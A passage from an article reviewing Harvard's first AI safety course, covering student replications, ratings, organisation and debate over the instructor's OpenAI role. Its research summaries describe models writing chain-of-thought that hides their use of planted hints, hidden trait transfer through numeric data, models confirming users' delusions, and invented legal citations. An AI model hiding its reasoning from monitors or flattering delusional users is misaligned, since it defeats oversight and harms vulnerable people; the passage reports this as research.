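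For the version with training, they restricted a rank-16 adapter to different parts of the model. Training only the first layer's MLP modules, which process each position in the text separately, transferred the trait, but training that layer's attention did not. The adapter made the animal concept appear at the marker that opens the user's turn, before the model had processed any of the user's words.

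They also tested persona vectors as a filter. Numbers from a dolphin-loving teacher scored no higher on a "likes dolphins" vector than neutral numbers did, so the filter would not have caught them. But for animals that had shown no subliminal learning, training on the higher-scoring half of the numbers created the preference, and training on the other half reduced it below the starting level. The scores must therefore contain some information about the trait.

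*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a separate paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, also found that early layers are critical and that the effect is fragile. Other researchers have reported that the effect depends on the adapter and disappears when all of the model's weights are trained, which would make the students' finding more about adapters than about models. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this with its own experiments.

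### Does the written reasoning match the answer?

In *Evaluating CoT Faithfulness*, Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger planted hints in difficult science questions from a test called GPQA. If a model uses a hint but writes its chain of thought as if it had worked out the answer alone, the reasoning is unfaithful and would mislead a person monitoring it. The group varied whether the hint was right, whether it took several steps to work out, and whether it gave an answer's letter or an argument.

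Simple wrong hints produced large amounts of unfaithful reasoning, and complex ones produced less. This result extends 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a later replication of their design, explains the logic. A model can copy a simple hint without comment, but if using the hint takes real work, the model may need to write that work down. The finding is encouraging for monitoring because a complicated harmful plan is more like a complex hint than a simple one. It provides less evidence about harmful acts that take little thought.

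The students also found that reasoning can be just as unfaithful with correct hints as with incorrect ones. But *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which tested thirty models, found that models were more faithful about incorrect hints, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a model that gets the right answer may have solved the problem without the hint. When the judge checked only whether the model mentioned the hint, the gap shrank to about 21 points but remained for all thirty models.

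### Invented cases in legal complaints

Benjamin Murphy, a Harvard law student, studied the use of AI by people who represent themselves in court. They increasingly use it to write their documents, but they usually can't tell a real precedent from an invented one. Courts have fined some of them for citing invented precedents.

For *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy had five OpenAI models draft 1,500 complaints under Massachusetts law. The complaints covered three kinds of claim, which were a tenant's complaint against a landlord, a request to change a custody order, and a negligence suit. Each kind had ten stories, and each story had ten sets of names and details. GPT-5 mini extracted the citations, and a program looked them up in CourtListener, a free database of case law.

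The best model, GPT-5.1, invented 5.6% of the cases it cited, and the worst invented more than 30%. At GPT-5.1's rate, a complaint with ten citations has about a 44% chance of containing at least one invented case, if errors are independent. The true rates may be slightly lower, because CourtListener is incomplete and a real case with an unusual citation format could be counted as invented.

For the real cases, GPT-5 mini also judged whether each one supported the sentence that cited it. For every model, fewer than half did. Murphy called these figures "suspiciously low" and checked some by hand. Some errors were genuine, such as a complaint that asked a court to change a custody order but cited a case in which the court had expressly declined to consider such a change. In other instances, the AI judge was too strict and rejected a relevant case because its list of factors did not match exactly.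 The result for invented cases is therefore much more reliable than the result for misused ones, because it rests on a database lookup rather than an AI's opinion.

The problem seems to persist for the people Murphy worried about. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that free and low-cost models are probably inventing legal material no less often than before. Models are getting better at checking citations, but they can only use sources they can access, and people without lawyers often lack access to full legal databases.

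### Conversations with delusional users

In *AI-induced psychosis*, Chung, Liu and colleagues repeated Tim Hua's evaluation of whether models reinforce a user's delusions over a long conversation. xAI's Grok 3 played nine users with paranoid, grandiose or similar beliefs, each for 12 turns, and GPT-4o graded the replies of four models. Kimi K2 Thinking confirmed delusions least and GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, but all four confirmed them at least some of the time.

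The group then tested three remedies on GPT-4o only. Periodic reality checks, which they called grounding, cut the average score for confirming delusions by 47%, from 1.95 to 1.04. Instructions to behave like a therapist cut it by 29%, and combining both with summaries of the user's beliefs cut it by 39%. The difference between the combination and grounding alone is small enough to be due to chance. The poster gives the scale as 1 to 5, but it probably started at 0, because an average of 1.04 with the reported spread requires some scores below 1.

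The reality checks look promising because they require few resources and their benefit grew as the conversation went on. The evidence is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the main test treated 408 ratings as independent. They seem to come from only about 36 conversations, and replies within a conversation influence one another. GPT-4o also graded its own replies, and no clinician reviewed the grades. The group lists evaluation by clinicians as future work.

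The name is also disputed. Chung and colleagues used "psychosis" in a practical, non-clinical sense. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), a later study of how conversation history affects such replies, argues that the term overstates the clinical picture because the cases reported so far mostly involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features. It also describes systematic research on the subject as sparse, which makes a student replication more useful.

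## What Barak, his staff and the students said they learned

Barak published his first assessment, *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, on 27 September 2025, after four of the thirteen classes. He seemed most pleased with the weekly experiments. He had worried that groups would not manage anything in the time available, but found that even failed attempts were worth presenting, because researchers rarely hear about dead ends. He also liked the mix of students and being outside the "SF bubble". Students came to his office hours to talk about the future of AI, whereas normally nobody comes, or someone comes with a technical question about homework. He thought the pre-reading and the remote guests were working too.

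Barak was less happy with his time management, after a group exercise overran and pushed that week's experiment into the next class. He also wondered about the balance between technical and philosophical material, because he always fears that students learn less when they get too little hands-on work. He called the course a "tasting menu", since many of its subjects deserve a course of their own, though he wasn't sure he wanted to change that.

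Barak promised a longer recap after the end of term but does not seem to have published one. The September post is his last on LessWrong's page on the course, and *ML Theory seminar*, the category of his blog that covers his teaching, has nothing between the July 2025 introduction and the notes from fall 2026. The fullest accounts of how the term ended come from Rinberg and the students.

### The ratings

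Harvard's Q report covers 65 enrolled students, of whom 44 responded, though fewer answered each question. Scores run from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent).

| Question | Answers | Course mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Barak overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
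| Barak's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Usefulness of Barak's feedback | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

The overall score is high, and chance variation among the 35 raters doesn't explain its gap from the department's mean of 3.99, which is about three times the standard error of 0.15. The 30 students who gave no overall rating are a bigger concern. If they would have averaged about 3.5, halfway between "good" and "very good", the whole class would have matched the department's mean, and that is plausible. But students skip evaluations in other courses too, so the same bias may well inflate the department's figure. The gap in feedback scores, 0.09 points, is too small to be meaningful.

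Self-selection is harder to correct for. Every student had done a research replication to get in, and the staff had chosen students partly for their interest. Chooi, Siwek and Wang write in their notes on the first class that Wang enrolled to find out what safety really means and how to contribute to the technical work. The ratings show that students who badly wanted this course mostly enjoyed it, but are a poor guide to how students would rate a required course with the same syllabus.

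Harvard also asked students whether the course had affected their future studies or jobs, but again not in which direction. Of the 32 who answered, 9 chose "very much so", 9 "quite a bit", 8 "moderately", 5 "somewhat" and 1 "not at all". One student now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it soon. Another said the course had strengthened an existing wish to work on it. A third took some misalignment risks more seriously but still expected the main harms in the near future to be job losses, scams and cyberattacks.

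Nobody surveyed the students before the course or followed the applicants who didn't get in. An instructor with more qualified applicants than seats could fill the last few seats by lottery and survey both winners and losers a year later. This would give a fair comparison, though between small groups.

Rinberg also ran an informal survey, which 21 students answered. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* includes a summary of the responses that he produced with ChatGPT and lightly edited. He found the comments in the official survey very similar. Both surveys were anonymous, and many of the same people may have answered both, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

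### Was it technical enough?

Several students shared Barak's worry about technical depth. In four comments on how to improve the course, students asked for more technical material, such as interpretability methods or more time on week 2, when Barak covered some of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. One student called the course "Fake, but in an interesting way" and warned others not to expect to learn more machine learning. But another listed "very technical" among its strengths. The class included both law students and machine learning researchers, so no single level would have suited everyone.

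There was room for more work, though. The 32 students who reported their hours spent an average of 5.47 a week on the course outside class, with a median of 5. (Harvard left out answers of 31 hours or more.) Ten of 32 found the course easy or very easy, five found it difficult, and nobody found it very difficult. One student said most weeks took only an hour or two. Several asked for problem sets or more mini-projects, and one, who had enjoyed homework zero, was surprised that the regular weekly work was all reading.

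Barak wrote in September that weekly homework is hard to set in a course like this, and Rinberg thought the number of assignments was right. Weekly homework would probably be a mistake, since it's hard to see what a problem set on content policy would contain. Two or three problem sets in the most technical weeks would be easier to write and would give some mathematics to the students who wanted it.

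Rinberg's own remedy was to improve the weekly experiments. He thought they were a very good idea but needed more structure than any other part of the course. He would tell groups more clearly what to aim for, and offer extra credit or let an experiment replace the midterm assignment. With one group of about four presenting each week, though, thirteen classes have room for only about 52 students, so some of a class of 65 would still have to do the midterm.

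### Late instructions, thin feedback

Students agreed more about the course's organisation. At the start of term, Harvard's course website said only that the staff would settle the assignments, project and other requirements later. One student had already committed to another team project that term and hadn't planned for this one. A mini-project group wasn't sure how closely it had to match the original results and asked the staff near the deadline. Another student complained that the staff changed requirements or deadlines with less than a week to go.

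Rinberg mostly agreed. He would start the final projects before November and publish the grading rubrics early, because in 2025 the staff didn't always have them ready when they set an assignment. Peter Henderson had taught a comparable seminar at Princeton the previous spring. Its website, *COS 598A* (2025), gives the weight of each part of the grade and lists the project proposal for 7 March and the final paper for 6 May. Henderson's students had two months between the proposal and the paper, compared with about two weeks at Harvard.

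Rinberg thinks the late rubrics did little harm because most students were at graduate level and could work out what the staff expected. He doubts the course would have gone as well for undergraduates, since it relied on students who wanted to learn and didn't worry much about grades. About half the students were in fact undergraduates, but experienced ones. Homework zero, the entrance test, had probably selected for the attitude he describes, so a teacher who drops that test will need clear rubrics much more than Barak did.

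Late changes to the reading are easier to defend. One student disliked that Barak changed topics and readings less than a week before class, while another praised him for assigning papers that came out that week. It is difficult to assign papers that new without changing the reading late. Deadlines and grading criteria don't depend on the latest papers, so a teacher can set those before term and leave the reading list open.

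Students were split on the feedback. Of the 32 who rated it, 12 called it excellent and nine called it fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote "Barely any feedback", while another found it thorough and helpful. Some of this may depend on which teaching fellow a group dealt with, since one student praised Rinberg and wished the others had been more present. The assignments may also have contributed. A grader can check a replication quickly by comparing two charts, but the comparison doesn't show a student why they differ or what to try next. Barak's recommendations don't address feedback directly, but he suggests having each student comment on one or two other groups' proposals, which would at least give every group another reader.

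The easiest complaint to fix was about logistics. Students messaged the staff on Slack, read on Perusall, submitted work through Google Forms and found the syllabus on Barak's personal website. Canvas, the university's standard course platform, had nothing on it. One student called this setup "a bit chaotic", and many respondents to Rinberg's survey wanted everything in one place.

### Who did the work

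Rinberg says he spent a lot of time on the course, and that it depended on staff who were willing to do so. He held most of the project meetings and wrote the long list of suggested projects. At first he wasn't sure the list had been worth the effort, but he decided he would do it again because the suggestions probably also helped groups that didn't choose one.

One student blamed the late changes on Barak and the others being "rather tuned-out" while a single "great, hardworking" teaching fellow devised the assignments. Another comment described Barak as "checked-out" from about halfway through the term, and said he held few office hours and left too much to the guests. But 23 of the 28 students who rated how well he generated enthusiasm chose "excellent", and one student called him the best lecturer they had ever had. His below-average score for accessibility fits the complaint about office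 hours, but only 24 students answered that question.

Rinberg expects later runs of the course to take less time because the structure now exists. He has published the assignment descriptions and rubrics, which should save other universities some work too. Staff will still need to meet with students, and Rinberg's knowledge of the field helped in those meetings because he could understand a project quickly. Anyone planning a similar course should probably find at least two people who know the field that well.

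### OpenAI and room for dissent

Barak's job at OpenAI raised concerns that he would favour his employer and that the course would not be critical enough of the AI industry in general.

The notice on the course website addressed the first. It said the class would discuss models from several companies, and it encouraged students to use several in their own work. Anyone with a concern could contact Barak, his staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. Barak added that he would consider it a great success if graduates went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

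In his September post, Barak wrote that he wasn't sure how well he was handling the conflict. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI, and he knew its Model Spec and its research on deliberative alignment best. Deliberative alignment trains a model on the text of its safety rules so that it recalls and reasons about them before answering. Aaron Scher, commenting on LessWrong, was surprised because many AI safety programmes attract speakers from across the field. He suggested sending some cold emails. Barak replied by listing seven guests from elsewhere who had already agreed to come: three from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

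That is a reasonable answer on OpenAI, but it doesn't address the second concern, because all seven worked for AI companies or for groups that specialise in AI safety. The harshest critic in the Q report wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", even though, in the student's view, much of that work is speculative and has serious problems. The student wanted the whole class to debate it, and wanted more encouragement to question the guests. The room's group tables made debate harder because it was hard to see everyone. The student also objected to almost every class going on YouTube, calling this "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial".

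It's hard to know how many others felt this way. The complaint appears twice in the Q report, nearly word for word, so one student seems to have pasted it in both places. A later remark about the recordings, partly in capitals, probably comes from the same person. When Harvard asked whether students felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, 27 of 29 agreed and two disagreed. One student wrote that people's willingness to share their opinions made it possible to discuss such topics "with civility", and another wrote that Barak valued everyone's questions and opinions.

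In Rinberg's survey, students expressed "a reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guests and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Only a small share thought that recording dampened discussion, so the lack of time was probably the bigger problem. Barak let outside speakers opt out of being recorded, but the website offered students no such choice. He could easily have switched off the camera for part of each class.

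Barak had expected the students to tell him how well he had handled his conflict of interest, but Harvard's form had no question about it. Nobody accused him of favouring OpenAI in the published comments. Some students saw his position as an advantage, because it brought in well-known guests and gave students a sense of what people inside the companies were discussing.

The question came up again in the comments on Rinberg's LessWrong post. One commenter was glad that good universities were teaching such courses but worried about this one's closeness to OpenAI. The company's alignment blog had described developing and deploying AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which the commenter considered at least as dangerous as building mirror-life bacteria (synthetic organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). The commenter feared that courses like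 this one dismiss such dangers in favour of short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies. The syllabus doesn't really support this, since Barak gave recursive self-improvement its own week, with a paper on intelligence explosions as required reading, and spent another week on scheming.

A second commenter thought it acceptable for the instructor to be close to OpenAI as long as he makes clear that many reasonable people find what AI companies do highly irresponsible, and was inclined to trust that Barak had done so. This standard goes beyond the notice, which disclosed Barak's job but did not mention that anyone objects to such jobs. The commenter was more concerned that academic computer science rarely gives people with stronger worries about AI the chance to teach a course.

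### Paper debates at Princeton

Henderson's course at Princeton made room for criticism more directly. Paper debates counted for 35% of the grade, participation for 15% and the project for 50%. From the second week, each class had two debates of 30 to 45 minutes. One student presented a paper in at most eight minutes, two criticised it and two defended it, as if they were reviewing it for a conference. Critics had to be specific, so they couldn't call the experiments unconvincing without naming the ones that were missing. The rest of the class then joined in. They scored the paper before and after the debate, and the staff shared both scores.

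This would have answered much of the "gospel" complaint. A student who might hesitate to challenge a famous guest has to find fault when assigned to, and the rest of the class hears a defence. But the scores measure persuasion, and a confident critic can persuade a class to reject a good paper. No published evaluation shows that Princeton's students ended up more critical than Harvard's.

Barak knew the Princeton course because he had given a guest lecture in it on deliberative alignment in March 2025. Copying it in full would have been difficult with 65 students. Each Princeton student took part in two debates. At Harvard, that would have required 26 panels of five, or about two a week, and taken up roughly half of every class. One debate per student would have required only 13 panels. Barak could have fitted one into most weeks by shortening the lectures, which at least one student found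 too long.

### Fall 2026 and other universities

The course returned in fall 2026 in much the same format. The class still met on Thursdays, with lecture videos and at least some experiments. The student notes now appear on Barak's own blog, where he has posted those for the first six lectures, up to 8 October (Barak, 2026).

Barak did change the programme for 2026. Carlini's class was now about AI's cyber capabilities, and economics moved up from the ninth week to the fifth. Guests appeared in at least four of the first six classes, compared with two a year earlier, which would not have satisfied any student who thought Barak left too much to guests. But the range of guests was wider. The class on recursive self-improvement, which had no listed guest in 2025, had the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised the company. John Schulman,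 an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, spoke on grading and reward hacking. It is hard to tell from lecture notes whether students got their rubrics earlier or more time for their projects.

Other teachers have started to use the material. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Academy in Toronto, lists Barak's lecture notes alongside notes from Toronto and Cornell. Students are graded only on a final project, and one week covers agency and decision theory, which are close to the agent foundations that Barak left out.

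Rinberg wants more universities to run such a course, and argues that it doesn't need famous guests. He may not be right about the guests, since Harvard's students praised them more often than most other parts of the course. His stronger argument is that many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and universities are well placed to find out when those results fail to hold. Students can contribute to that by doing replications in class, even without famous guests.

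Other universities may find money for the course easier to get than a teaching fellow who knows the field and can give it as much time as Rinberg did. A grantmaker at cG, apparently the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replied to Rinberg's post with an interest form for faculty and graduate students at research universities who want to run a version of the course, and said cG might help with administrative costs. Computing is fairly cheap. Barak offered each group up to $500, and Rinberg counts about 23 final projects, a few more than the course website lists, so the total would have been at most about $11,500.
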